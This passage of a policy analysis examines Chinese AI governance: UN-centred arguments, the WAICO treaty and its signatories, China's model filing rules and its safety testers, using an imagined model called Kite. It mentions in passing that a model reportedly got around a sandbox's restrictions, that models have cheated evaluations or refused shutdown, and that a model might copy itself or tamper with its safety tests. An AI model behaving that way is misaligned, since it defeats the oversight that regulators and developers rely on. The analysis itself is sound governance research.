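Beijing presents AI governance through the UN as a matter of fairness. Xi's keynote in Shanghai in July 2026 was titled "Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System for Global AI Governance", according to *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Attends the High-Level Meeting* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. China's State Council Information Office makes the argument most fully in its white paper. It argues that every country should help write the rules because AI affects them all. It adds that only equal participation builds enough trust for countries to work together, and that only rules made this way will win wide recognition and "rest on solid legal ground".

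In Beijing's view, the alternative to governance through the United Nations is a club of rich states. In June 2026 the leaders of the G7, a group of large Western economies and Japan, discussed AI regulation with technology executives in France. The same month, Washington hosted a summit of Pax Silica, an American initiative on supply chains for chips, AI and rare earths, which then had 24 signatories. China belongs to neither group. At the launch of the white paper, a Chinese planning official said that China rejected "closed and exclusive development models" (Zhao, 2026, *China welcomes wider participation in global AI cooperation body*).

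Beijing has an obvious interest in this argument. It can expect more support among 193 states than in a group convened by Washington, and in the 2023 Initiative it condemned "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the AI supply chain, which fits American controls on chip exports. But the argument has merit. The Panel found that the United States has about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15 per cent. The other 191 UN members share the rest, yet a model that escapes control or helps a terrorist could harm any of them. UN Secretary-General António Guterres made a similar case in Geneva, where he welcomed a Dialogue that "gives every country a seat at the table" (ITU, 2026).

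China also coordinates AI policy in smaller groups, although it does not offer them as a substitute for the UN. In September 2025, China and eight other members of the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, a regional bloc that includes Russia and Iran, signed a declaration on AI. They supported the UN's central role and agreed to coordinate their own rules and standards "on the basis of respecting national sovereignty" (translation by Geopolitechs, *AI in Council of Heads of State of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization*). India, also a member, is not among the nine signatories.

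Equality between states also differs from equality between people, because it gives each government the right to speak for everyone in its territory, including researchers and citizens who may want stricter oversight than their government does.

### Consensus and the limits it sets

Critics of the UN route can point out that if every state has to agree, the least willing one sets the limit. A simple illustration shows how quickly the odds fall. If each of 193 governments independently had a 99 per cent chance of accepting an inspection clause, the chance that all of them would accept it is

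0.99¹⁹³ ≈ 0.14,

or about one in seven. Real governments bargain and influence each other, and consensus at the UN usually means only that nobody formally objects, so these odds are not a forecast. But a country with frontier developers has much more to lose from inspections than most others and is much more likely to object.

The white paper concedes that multilateral agendas are "often left discussed but undecided, or decided but not implemented". It blames countries that refuse to meet their obligations, and complains that "a certain major power", evidently the United States, has left international agreements and withdrawn funding. Its proposed remedies are greater efficiency, better emergency response and more transparency. A body that checks whether governments have carried out decisions would address the failure to implement them more directly.

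Beijing's supporters can fairly reply that a smaller group would not solve the problem of consent. If the G7 adopted an inspection rule, its inspectors would still need China's permission to enter a data centre in Shenzhen. A majority vote in the General Assembly would not help either, because its resolutions generally do not bind states.

Wide participation would also strengthen the market bans that the Venice signatories suggested. If seven countries banned Kite, its developer could still sell to most of the world, but a ban by 150 could ruin the developer. Governments are more likely to enforce such a ban if they helped write the rule. A body with near-universal membership can also conduct inspections. Most of the world's states belong to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which has inspectors.

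This is a convincing defence of the UN as a place to negotiate, but it makes the gap in Beijing's proposals harder to explain. If universal membership and inspections are compatible, Chinese officials could propose both. They could, for example, ask the Panel to study verification methods or suggest that countries observe each other's safety tests before recognising the results. Neither step would require foreign access to model weights, and both would fit the principle of sovereign equality if they applied to every country.

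The United States would have to agree too. Tanner and colleagues summarise a July 2026 discussion in which policy experts doubted that the General Assembly would produce anything substantial unless Washington and Beijing first cooperated on a specific problem, such as how to respond to incidents with open-weight models. Starting that way would weaken the promise of an equal voice, since two countries would write the first draft of a rule before the other 191 discussed it.

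## The World AI Cooperation Organization

Nine days after the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance closed in Geneva, China and 28 other states signed an agreement in Shanghai to set up the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). WAICO is the only one of Beijing's main AI governance proposals that has become a treaty, so it is the best evidence of whether Beijing wants an institution with the right to demand records or enter buildings.

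### From a speech to a treaty

Premier Li Qiang proposed the organisation on 26 July 2025, in his keynote at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. Vice foreign minister Ma Zhaoxu said it would begin by drafting technical and ethical guidelines and would admit any willing government, according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China*. At the same conference, Geoffrey Hinton supported an international consortium to address emerging risks from AI. Beijing had not yet released details of a charter, so Li's organisation could still have become a similar body.

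Xi Jinping promoted the plan in autumn 2025 at the summit of APEC, the forum of Pacific economies, in Gyeongju, South Korea. Concordia AI, in its newsletter *AI Safety in China*, took this as a sign that Beijing remained committed to WAICO, but noted that the organization's timetable, leadership and structure were still unclear. It added that APEC's AI discussions seemed to focus more on development than on safety.

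Little was heard of the plan until 17 June 2026, when Chinese officials announced at the press conference launching their white paper on global governance that they were speeding up preparations. The Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, a research centre at Fudan University in Shanghai, describes the announcement in *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026). According to CGTN (2026), the Chinese state broadcaster's international channel, the official reason was to answer developing countries' call to close the digital divide.

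The agreement was ready a month later. Foreign Minister Wang Yi signed it for China on 16 July, the day before Xi opened that year's World AI Conference. Several countries sent politicians responsible for the economy or technology. Kazakhstan's minister of artificial intelligence and Indonesia's coordinating minister for economic affairs signed for their countries.

The signatories met again in Shanghai on 17 July to discuss global governance, industrial cooperation and how to get WAICO running, according to *世界人工智能合作组织(WAICO)推进会成功召开* (2026), from the Shanghai business news outlet 第一财经. The foreign ministry hosted the meeting with the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency. China's internet regulator, which runs the domestic filing system for AI services, was not a host. This suggests that Beijing saw WAICO first as a matter for diplomats and industrial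 planners, though the regulator may have a role later.

### Who has signed

Eight more states signed at the end of July, most of them through their ambassadors in China. The Center for Global AI Innovative Governance records the signatures in *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). The table follows the list in *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* by SESEC, a European project that tracks standardisation in China. SESEC counts Russia as part of Asia.

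| Region | Signed on 16 July 2026 | Signed on 30–31 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Asia | Cambodia, China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Oman, Pakistan, Russia, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan | Brunei, Iran, Vietnam |
| Africa | Algeria, Cameroon, Ethiopia, Kenya, Lesotho, Mozambique, Republic of the Congo, Senegal, South Africa, Zambia | Sudan, Tanzania, Togo |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua, Venezuela | Dominica |
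| Europe | Belarus, Serbia | Georgia |

The number of signatories later reached 38, according to *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* on the Russian business site Klerk.ru, which does not name the newest one. SESEC quotes a Chinese estimate that the first 37 cover nearly half of the world's territory and population, though China and Russia account for a large part of both.

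No member of the G7 or the European Union signed in July. India, Egypt and the United Arab Emirates are also missing from SESEC's list, although, like China, all three belong to BRICS, a group of large emerging economies. Thailand is not on the list either, although its prime minister attended the conference. Britain, the United States and Singapore, which have some of the most experienced government evaluators of AI models, are not members.

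China is almost the only signatory whose companies train frontier models. If the agreement had included a right to inspect signatories' AI developers, inspectors would have spent nearly all their time in China and had no access to OpenAI or Anthropic. No government would readily accept such a one-sided arrangement. The lack of inspections in WAICO is therefore weaker evidence of Beijing's attitude than the lack of them in its United Nations proposals, because a UN rule would also cover American companies.

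But some checks would make sense even among these members. If the company behind Kite, the imagined model from Shenzhen, trained its next version in a rented data centre in Malaysia, China and Malaysia could exchange registration records through WAICO without involving the United States.

### What the agreement provides

WAICO is an independent intergovernmental organisation, according to *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Its purpose is to promote "international cooperation and global governance on artificial intelligence" and keep AI's development beneficial, safe and fair. "Global governance" can mean anything from seminars to inspections, so developers cannot infer much from this purpose about what to expect.

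The main organ is a Council, which takes decisions that a Secretariat carries out. SESEC reports that the Council may also admit other states and intergovernmental organisations as observers, and set up subsidiary bodies and working groups. Observer status could be useful for countries that do not want to join. For example, if the Council set up a group on testing methods, the British government could ask to follow its work as an observer.

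Jiemian's version of the chair's statement from the Shanghai conference lists "respecting the sovereignty of countries" among WAICO's guiding principles, along with equality between states and the purposes of the UN Charter. As in Beijing's other texts, the principle does not forbid inspections. But lawyers interpret a treaty's clauses in light of its purpose, so a government that wanted to keep WAICO's staff out could cite the principle to argue for a narrow reading of any unclear clause.

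The ministry and SESEC do not specify how the Council votes. With 38 members, a simple majority would be 20 and a two-thirds majority 26, so the others could outvote China under either rule. Under consensus, any member, including China, could block a decision. Consensus is plausible because Beijing asked for it in 2023, when it proposed a UN institution to govern AI. It is also unclear from the published summaries whether the Council can do more than make recommendations. If it cannot, even a majority vote would matter less.

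Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, explains that Article 9 regulates WAICO's finances and that members owe annual contributions to its budget. Under Article 17, a member that wants to withdraw must give at least a year's written notice and still pay what it owes. He thinks some members may seriously consider leaving if the organisation's future comes into doubt.

A large training run takes about 100 days, so if WAICO ever acquired a right to check training runs, the year's notice would prevent a government from avoiding a check on a suspicious run by resigning when it began. The budget could be a bigger problem. If members pay according to the size of their economies, China will pay for most of the organisation, and WAICO's staff would find it hard to investigate Chinese companies. The formula may be different, though, and a voluntary donor could have just as much influence.

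The summaries by the ministry and SESEC do not mention a procedure for settling disputes. If there is none, two members who disagreed about whether a Chinese test report was honest would have to negotiate or take the matter to the Council.

### Ratification and the first meetings

Signing a treaty does not always make a state a party to it, though the press often calls all of WAICO's signatories members. After signing, many governments must still approve the text at home and then notify the depositary, the government that keeps the treaty's official records. China is the depositary for WAICO.

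Russia has taken the first of these steps. Its government accepted the agreement by decree and told the foreign ministry to notify Beijing, according to Tatar-inform's *Кабмин РФ принял соглашение о создании всемирной организации по ИИ*. Klerk.ru gives 26 November 2026 as the date when the decree took effect and also as the date when the agreement enters into force. It may have confused the two, because a treaty of this kind usually takes effect once a set number of states have accepted it, and that is unlikely to happen on the day of the Russian decree.

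The organisation was still settling its leadership in early August, according to SESEC. The signatories later met in Beijing for what Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics* calls WAICO's first summit. Much of the work was preparation. Iranian state broadcaster IRIB's *پیشنهاد ایران برای ایجاد دپارتمان اخلاق هوش مصنوعی* reports four expert sessions on the structure of the Council, the Secretariat and the financial rules. Emadoddin Fatemizadeh, an Iranian technology official who took part, said that the texts were not final and that he hoped the Council would hold its first formal meeting the following month.

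The treaty therefore left important decisions to these later documents. They could add useful duties, such as reporting incidents on a common form. But a financial rulebook or staffing plan cannot create a right to enter a member's data centres unless the treaty provides a basis for one.

### Can WAICO oversee anyone?

The scientists asked for institutions that could register models, demand information, set common rules, check whether states and developers follow them, and impose consequences for violations. The table compares WAICO with this list. It relies on the summaries by the foreign ministry and SESEC and on *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) by the RCC, a regional body of mostly post-Soviet communications authorities.

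| Function | Evidence on the agreement | Can WAICO do it? |
|---|---|---|
| Keep a registry of frontier models | The summaries mention none | Perhaps a voluntary one; no known duty to register |
| Demand disclosure from states or developers | The summaries mention no duty to report | No known power |
| Set binding standards | Harmonising technical standards is one of the main functions | It can work on standards; whether they bind members is unknown |
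| Audit developers or national regulators | The summaries mention no auditors | No known power |
| Inspect sites, chips, records or weights | The summaries mention no inspectors or right of access | Almost certainly not |
| Penalise a violation | The summaries mention no penalties | Unknown, even for unpaid contributions |

A summary can omit a clause, so if it does not mention a reporting duty, that is only weak evidence that the treaty lacks one. The absence of any mention of inspections is stronger evidence, because a right for foreign officials to enter Chinese data centres would have been the most remarkable part of the treaty, and both its supporters and its critics would have had a reason to mention it.

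WAICO's staff could not give themselves such a right either. An international organisation has the powers that its members give it. Lawyers also recognise implied powers, which an organisation needs to do its job, but WAICO can train officials and bring companies together without seeing anyone's model weights. To create the right, the members would have to amend the agreement or sign a separate one.

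According to SESEC, WAICO's three priorities are building up countries' AI skills and access to the technology, matching suppliers with customers, and supporting the UN. The matching work could produce something a little like a registry. If WAICO keeps a catalogue of models that members can buy or download, an official in Zambia may find Kite there with a description of what it does. But the company decides what to list, and it would have no reason to include a model that failed a safety test or one that it keeps for its own use. The registries the scientists want would cover any model above the threshold.

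WAICO's development mission does not in itself prevent it from inspecting. The International Atomic Energy Agency helps countries use nuclear technology and also checks what they do with nuclear material, because its members gave it both tasks. WAICO's published priorities include only assistance.

That mission still affects what members will want from the organization. At the Shanghai conference, Cambodia's prime minister asked for broader access to advanced models and computing power, according to a Caixin Global summary labeled as AI-generated. Xi offered developing countries 5,000 training places over five years. At the Beijing meeting, the Iranian diplomat Mohammad Reza Ghaebi called for affordable access to models and infrastructure. Governments that hope for such help from China may hesitate to accuse a Chinese developer of hiding a dangerous test result.

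WAICO's members could still make demands as customers. If ten African members wanted to use Kite in their hospitals, they could together refuse to buy it until the developer showed them its safety tests and let an expert of their choice repeat a few. WAICO would be a convenient place to organise this, and it would need no power over the developer, who could decline and lose the sale. The method would fail if Kite's weights were free to download, because there would be no purchase to withhold.

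### Influence without authority

The case for taking WAICO seriously rests more on standards than on enforcement. *The real purpose of Waico, China's AI club*, an opinion article in Singapore's Business Times, argues that WAICO does not need authority to shape how the world uses AI. This is plausible given the functions RCC lists, which include technical standards, making AI systems work together, and supporting open-source software.

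Influence of this kind can build up without any vote. For example, a Kenyan official might attend a course in Shanghai and learn to evaluate models with Chinese tests. Her ministry might then write those tests into its purchasing rules because nobody on its staff knows another method, and a developer in Nairobi might design its product to pass them. After a few years, a company that wants to sell in Kenya would have to follow the Chinese standard, even though Kenya never accepted a binding rule. SESEC regards it as an open question whether WAICO will lead to real pluralism or to "de facto adoption of Chinese-led standards".

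The effect on safety depends on what the standards cover. If they deal only with file formats and connections between systems, they will help Chinese companies sell software and do little else. If they include a good test of whether a model can copy itself or help with cyberattacks, dozens of governments could learn to use it within a few years. At the Shanghai conference, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged mutually recognised standards for testing models, identifying risks and assigning liability, according to Caixin Global's summary. WAICO could adopt such standards without changing its treaty.

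Even with a shared test, Kenya could only partly check what Kite's developer reports. Kenya could repeat the test on the finished product, but it would not discover an earlier version that failed or an undeclared version still in the laboratory.

### Relation to the United Nations

WAICO is outside the UN system, as Caixin Global notes in its summary. It has its own treaty, members and budget, and the UN General Assembly cannot give it orders. Beijing nevertheless presents it as helping the UN. One of the three priorities SESEC lists is to support the UN's role and carry out the Global Digital Compact.

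A separate organisation has some practical advantages. WAICO will have its own staff and an annual budget, while the UN's panel and dialogue on AI have neither a permanent mandate nor a budget of their own. WAICO's members can also start work without persuading countries that have no interest in it.

Being separate from the UN would not prevent WAICO from overseeing developers. States can create a capable inspectorate outside the UN if they want one. The International Atomic Energy Agency, for example, has its own treaty and is not part of the UN Secretariat.

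Guterres attended the signing and called WAICO a "natural development" of China's 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative, according to *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), from the state news agency Xinhua. He also said that a handful of countries or companies could not govern AI and that "every nation needs a seat at the table". Beijing can fairly cite this welcome from the UN's most senior official, but it did not make WAICO a UN agency or give it a mandate from the other UN member states.

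His second remark also sets a standard that WAICO does not yet meet. WAICO has 38 signatories, so 155 of the UN's 193 members have no seat on its Council. They may join, but the founders have already agreed on the treaty and are now drafting the accompanying rules. Beijing argues in its white paper that countries accept rules more readily if they helped to write them. By that reasoning, countries that join later have less reason to trust WAICO than the founders do.

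### The charge that it divides governance

Critics see WAICO as one of two rival camps. According to the Center for International Security and Strategy, a research centre at Tsinghua University, some people in American policy circles see it as China's response to Pax Silica, Washington's supply-chain initiative. The centre regrets that mistrust has grown just as both governments have come to treat AI safety as a strategic issue. SESEC, from a European point of view, suggests that WAICO can be seen as the product of a long effort to build an alternative to existing rules, and compares the pattern to the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of infrastructure projects abroad.

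If this is right, it would be bad for safety, because two groups of states might develop different tests for the same danger. A developer that failed one group's test could advertise that it had passed the other's, and neither group would have a reason to trust the other's results. The red lines that the scientists proposed in 2024 were supposed to prevent this by applying everywhere.

Some members' statements will make it harder for Washington to take part. Ghaebi told the Beijing meeting that American and Israeli use of AI in the war against Iran had led to the deaths of 168 schoolchildren, according to Tehran Times. He asked the international community to counter the military use of AI, a subject that the new UN panel and dialogue may not address. Members are entitled to raise it, but an American delegation is unlikely to join a body where it expects to face most of the accusations.

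China's official reply is that WAICO excludes nobody. The chair's statement describes it as "open to all countries" and willing to cooperate with other international organisations. Beijing has also invited the European Commission to join, according to a report from Brussels relayed by the Azerbaijani outlet Zerkalo.az in *Китай предложил ЕС присоединиться к альянсу в сфере ИИ*. The EU had already joined Pax Silica, so membership of one group need not rule out the other.

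In the same chair's statement, the Chinese hosts ask governments to pay attention to "the fragmentation of global AI governance", though they evidently do not think their new organisation adds to it. This view has some merit, since the G7 had discussed AI rules for years without most of WAICO's members, and a country with no influence in the G7 loses little by joining a body in Shanghai. Xi also warned in his conference speech against "overstretching the national security concept", which The Business Times takes as a rebuke to American policy.

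Open membership is a better reply to the charge that WAICO is exclusive than to the charge that it is divisive. An organisation open to everyone can still attract only one side's friends, particularly if China hosts it, keeps its treaty records and supplies much of the technology that members want. The best way to test the Chinese reply would be to invite evaluators from outside the membership to help design WAICO's safety standards. Beijing would give up very little by doing so, and the Council appears able to allow it through its power to admit observers and form working groups.

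### What Chinese scholars expect

Chinese specialists on AI governance have mostly presented WAICO as a gain in representation. A week after the conference opened, Tsinghua's centre released a podcast episode about the event and the new organisation. The guests included Yao Xu, who helps run the Fudan centre. The introduction to the episode, *From Shanghai to the World* (2026), emphasises a stronger voice for developing countries and the 5,000 training places. The episode also covers approaches to AI safety governance and the prospects for US-China cooperation within WAICO, but its outline does not mention any specific safety task for the organisation.

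At the Beijing meeting, Iran's delegation made a more concrete suggestion, which was to create a department of AI ethics within WAICO. Fatemizadeh said that several members liked the idea. He argued that neither technical progress nor ethics should hold the other back. Such a department could draft guidelines for companies like Kite's developer and employ people who understand safety tests. It would need permission from the company or the Chinese government to check whether the developer followed the guidelines.

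## Registration and testing of models inside China

Companies in China have had to declare certain algorithms to the government since 2022. The company behind Kite, the imagined model from Shenzhen, could not lawfully offer it to the Chinese public as a chatbot without following this procedure, so Beijing can hardly object to registration in principle. But officials designed the system for online services that might influence public opinion. They learn who runs a chatbot and how the company controls its answers, but much less about the model's dangerous capabilities.

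The procedure, *bei'an* or filing, belongs to the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, which is also in charge of online censorship.

### Three sets of rules

The CAC built the system in stages. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (2026), an overview by the Chinese law firm Han Kun, describes the first two. Rules in force since March 2022 cover services that use algorithms to recommend, rank or filter content, such as news feeds, short-video apps and search engines. Providers must file the algorithm and carry out a security assessment if the service has "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capability", meaning that it could spread opinions or bring people together to act.

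A second set of rules followed in January 2023 for "deep synthesis", the artificial generation of text, voices, images and virtual people. They require filing under the same conditions, but companies that only supply the technology must file as well as those that offer the service.

The third set, the interim measures on generative AI, took effect in August 2023 and applies to services that offer generated text, pictures, audio or video to the public in China. Providers must file if their service could influence opinion. A public chatbot presumably almost always could, since anyone can ask it about politics. The measures exempt research and applications that a company does not offer to the Chinese public, according to Mondaq's guide for companies, *企业AI备案了吗？*.

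### How Kite's developer would file

To launch a Kite chatbot, the developer would first assess its safety and then apply through the local cyberspace office. The developer would have to explain where the model comes from, what data it was trained on, what the service can do, and how it handles harmful content and other risks. The filing is complete once the CAC accepts it at the national level.

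In the opinion article *ما لم يفهمه الغرب عن سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي في الصين*, Sacks (2026), an American specialist on Chinese technology policy, describes "filing" as a review by regulators before launch. For public chatbots, China therefore already has something close to the licence in the Chinese version of the scientists' Oxford statement.

A bank that builds Kite into its own app follows a lighter procedure, which Chinese officials call registration (*dengji*). The bank tells the local office who runs the app, which filed model it uses and how the bank keeps the app safe. Mondaq describes a company that thought it could skip registration because the model's developer had already filed. Local inspectors disagreed and made the company correct the fault.

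The bank might have to make a full filing if it fine-tuned Kite and ran the new version itself. The published rules do not specify how much retraining makes a new model, so companies have to consider whether the weights have changed, whether the model can do substantially different things, and who controls it. The numerical cut-off that McKernon and colleagues suggest for their registry would be clearer.

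The register has grown quickly. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026) gives the latest official count: 1,245 filed services and 955 registered applications by 31 October 2026. The totals at the end of 2025 were 748 and 435, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026), so filings rose by two-thirds in ten months and registrations more than doubled. ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados* (2026) notes that these figures do not equal the number of models or companies. A model that a company is still training, or keeps for its own staff, need not appear in either count.

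### Tests, publication and penalties

The security assessment deals mainly with content. Singer and colleagues describe its primary focus under the 2023 measures as preventing politically sensitive output. TC260, the national committee that writes cybersecurity standards, spelled out the details in a 2024 technical document, which a national standard followed a year later. The document listed 31 risks in five groups:

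- violations of "core socialist values"
- discrimination
- commercial offences
- infringements of other people's rights
- unreliable answers in sensitive fields such as medicine

The developer could do the assessment itself or hire someone else to do it. The assessment had to use at least 1,000 questions from a test bank, and at least 90 per cent of the model's answers had to be acceptable. The model also had to refuse at least 95 per cent of a sample of questions it should not answer. None of the five groups concerns a model's ability to attack a power grid, copy itself or deceive its testers, so Kite could pass with all three abilities.

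The CAC publishes a list of filed services, and companies must display the model's name and filing number in their apps. Customers can therefore check that Kite is listed, as McKernon and colleagues wanted business customers to do. Officials in Brazil could also look up its number if Kite went on sale there, but the CAC does not publish the assessments, and the rules give no foreign government or international body a right to see them.

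Under the 2023 measures, regulators can apply the penalties in China's cybersecurity and data laws, or warn a company, order it to correct a fault and suspend its service. In June 2025 Shanghai's internet regulator summoned the company behind a companionship chatbot, Zhumengdao, over vulgar content. In April 2026 the CAC began a national campaign against abuses of AI, with missing filings among its first targets. According to Mondaq's guide, officials took action against more than 14,000 websites, apps, agents and other AI products in the first phase. That total covers all kinds of violations, not just missing filings. Mondaq's review of 2025, *2025年中国人工智能治理的关键进展*, found that penalties across the country mostly concerned content and missing filings.

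### The gaps in the register

Officials could use this system to find almost any company that offers a chatbot in China. The scientists wanted governments to find dangerous models, which requires a different trigger for registration and an earlier deadline.

| | Chinese filing | The scientists' registry |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A public service that could influence opinion | Computing power or capability above a threshold |
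| Timing | Before public launch | During training, in the Beijing statement |
| Models for internal use | Exempt | Included above the threshold |
| Open weights | Filing by those who offer a public service | Copies and derivatives included, in the Oxford statement |
| Main safety question | Will the service produce forbidden content? | Will the model stay within the red lines? |
| Who checks | The CAC and its local offices | National regulators, with an international audit of their rules |

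A homework helper with modest abilities may have to go through the full procedure, while a far more capable model in a laboratory does not. Suppose Kite's developer trains a successor and has it write the company's software for a year before releasing it to customers. The CAC would have no filing for the successor during that year, although the model could copy itself or tamper with its safety tests as well inside the company as outside.

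It is less clear how the rules apply to open-weight releases. A company that runs an unfiled open model on its own servers and offers it to the Chinese public normally has to file it. But publishing weights is not in itself a service that generates text or pictures, so the 2023 measures seem not to cover the release. The 2023 duty on suppliers of deep-synthesis technology might still apply to the developer. If it does not, a company that downloaded Kite, such as a start-up in Chengdu, could be the first to file it.

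The interim export register from October 2026 closes part of this gap for models that leave the country, but it does not require companies to submit safety tests. It covers exports already under way when the ministries announced it. ChinaTalk thinks Beijing is using the register to collect data before deciding which exports to license.

Foreigners can test a Chinese open-weight model without Beijing's permission. The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* cites researchers who say that Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, got around the restrictions of a sandbox, or sealed test environment, at the UK's AI Security Institute in August 2026. Foreign evaluators may therefore learn more about a model's dangerous abilities from their own tests than from its Chinese filing. But they can run these tests only after the model's release,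 and only if the developer publishes the weights.

### Loss of control in the AI Safety Governance Framework

Chinese officials do discuss the dangers that the filing system misses. The main document is TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework, which the committee first published in 2024 and has revised every September since. Version 2.0 (2025) added principles for trustworthy AI and wider social risks, such as effects on jobs and ethics, according to OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*. The committee released version 3.0 on 14 September 2026. It drafted the text under the CAC's guidance, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026).

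The preface to TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) says that AI has begun to show signs of improving itself, and raises the question of whether its development could go beyond what people can predict and control. One of the framework's five principles includes preventing loss of control. According to OhmyNews, the framework also discusses real cases in which models cheated in evaluations or refused to shut down, and sorts risks into five grades. Outlook India's *AI ‘Breaking Loose’* adds that it covers systems that acquire resources, copy themselves and seek power. The last two are also among the scientists' Beijing red lines.

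The framework's drafters also call innovation the "first priority". According to OhmyNews, their list of risks includes threats to national ideology and supply-chain disruption from foreign export controls. The framework is guidance and does not require developers to file anything. It matters because officials may later turn parts of it into standards and rules.

### From guidance to binding rules

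Officials have gone furthest in this direction with AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. In May 2026 the CAC, the economic planning agency and the industry ministry issued a policy that names "operational loss of control" as a security risk. Developers must become better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents. Officials have also begun drafting a mandatory safety standard for agents. Brian Tse of Concordia AI told Reuters, in a report carried by The Standard, that it would be the world's first.

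Existing standards for agents are weaker. *网信产业动态周报* (2026), a Chinese industry newsletter, describes seven guidance standards from July 2026, which include identity codes for agents. An investigator might use such a code to trace an attack to a particular agent built on Kite, but would not learn from it whether anyone had tested Kite for hacking ability.

The industry ministry has started building a safety benchmark for large models, according to *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026). The stated concerns include data leaks and false answers, which are more everyday problems than those in the framework.

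China also has the beginnings of an incident-reporting system. A TC260 guide from September 2025 sorts incidents at generative AI services into four levels of severity. Providers should report the more serious ones immediately if, for example, five occur within 24 hours or more than 10,000 users are affected. The scientists wanted incident tracking too, but the examples in Mondaq's review are large data leaks and serious violations of core socialist values. The threshold for affected users would also miss a model that tried to escape from a laboratory, because it would have no users.

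Two drafts would bring China's rules closer to the scientists' concerns. In one, from August 2025, the industry ministry and other agencies proposed ethics reviews for AI research, with a second review by experts for work on highly autonomous decision-making systems. These reviews would apply during development, which the filing rules do not cover.

In the other draft, the October 2026 proposal on exports, the ministries want to require licences for large models and ban the export of AI with strong offensive abilities. Colville, in *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble*, lists the signs of such abilities, which include high success rates at running malicious code, escaping from sandboxes and self-replication. Officials would have to measure these abilities to apply the ban, so Chinese regulators could soon need the kind of tests the scientists want. The ban would stop Kite's developer from sending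 such a model abroad, but not from building it or using it in China. It would not cover technology that is already public.

A general AI law could fill the remaining gaps, but China still had no unified national law on 4 November, according to Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026). The revised Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, includes provisions on AI ethics, risk monitoring and safety oversight, according to People's Daily's *Legal tools essential for AI regulation*. The State Council promised in its 2026 legislative plan to speed up comprehensive AI legislation, but the 14 drafts it intended to submit that year do not include an AI law, as National Law Review's *China’s 2026 Legislative Work Plan* (2026) shows.

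The day before, Wang Ruomeng, a senior official at the planning agency, had said the government would set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI. Developers would have to disclose safety risks, incidents and security flaws, according to Báo Mới's *Trung Quốc dự định ban hành bộ tiêu chuẩn về quản lý*. Standards for the whole life cycle could cover training runs and internal models. Wang also called for countries to share information about flaws, but the report mentions no compute threshold or access for foreign evaluators.

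### Who tests for dangerous abilities

Several Chinese institutions already run tests that the filing system does not include. They include CAICT, the industry ministry's research academy; the Shanghai AI Laboratory; the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence; and a Beijing safety institute that Zeng Yi directs. Singer and colleagues found that CAICT, the Shanghai laboratory and the Beijing academy between them test for anything from statements that might harm China's image to advice on making dangerous chemicals, but that the quality of the tests is sometimes unclear.

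The Shanghai laboratory's risk framework is the closest to the scientists' statements. Besides deception and self-replication, it covers hacking, biological and chemical weapons, manipulation, collusion between AI systems, and AI research that runs without human control. The laboratory's tests show that Chinese evaluators can look for these dangers, but Kite's developer does not need to pass such a test before launching it.

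CAICT also runs a set of voluntary safety commitments. By July 2025, 22 companies had agreed to have safety teams, test their models, protect data and infrastructure, and be open about how their models work. CAICT collected 43 examples of how companies carry out these commitments, but Concordia AI found them fairly generic, with little detail about what any one company does. An outsider could not tell from the published examples whether a company that signed had skipped its tests.

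These testers are not independent of the state. CAICT, for example, is under the industry ministry. Anthropic has proposed that independent monitors work inside AI companies. According to The Standard, Chinese officials have not proposed this and rely instead on duties for developers, official standards, security assessments and outside testing. An outside test of Kite would therefore most likely be run by a state-linked Chinese organization.

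### The China AI Safety and Development Association

Most of these testers belong to the China AI Safety and Development Association, which launched at an event alongside the Paris AI summit in February 2025. Its members include Tsinghua University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and CAICT. The China Center for Information Industry Development is also a member. Like CAICT, it is under the industry ministry, and it has ties to the chip and defence industries. Singer and colleagues suggest that it may have been included to represent the interests of industrial development. The association's listed address and telephone number are at Tsinghua.

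A network let the government avoid choosing one institution as the national leader on AI safety, after groups in Beijing and Shanghai had competed for the role. In July 2025 Huo Fupeng, who heads a centre at the planning agency, said publicly that the founders had set up the association "with the support of the government". Concordia AI calls this the first such confirmation by an official. Huo's statement shows that Beijing approves of the association, but not whether officials direct it.

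The association has no regulatory power, so it can ask Kite's developer for information but cannot require an answer. Britain's AI Security Institute is not a regulator either, but it tests models itself. In mid-2025, Singer and colleagues saw few signs that the Chinese association would do the same.

It would therefore be a poor fit for the international body in the Venice statement, which is supposed to bring together national authorities that can detect and respond to AI incidents. The CAC looks like a better candidate because it can demand filings and suspend services. But its main experience is with online content, so it might send the wrong people to a discussion of self-replicating models. The most practical solution would be for the association to provide the experts and the CAC to provide the authority. Other governments would then need to know which of the two had examined Kite,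 and whether the experts had seen the company's records or only a summary from the regulator.

### Content control or a basis for frontier oversight

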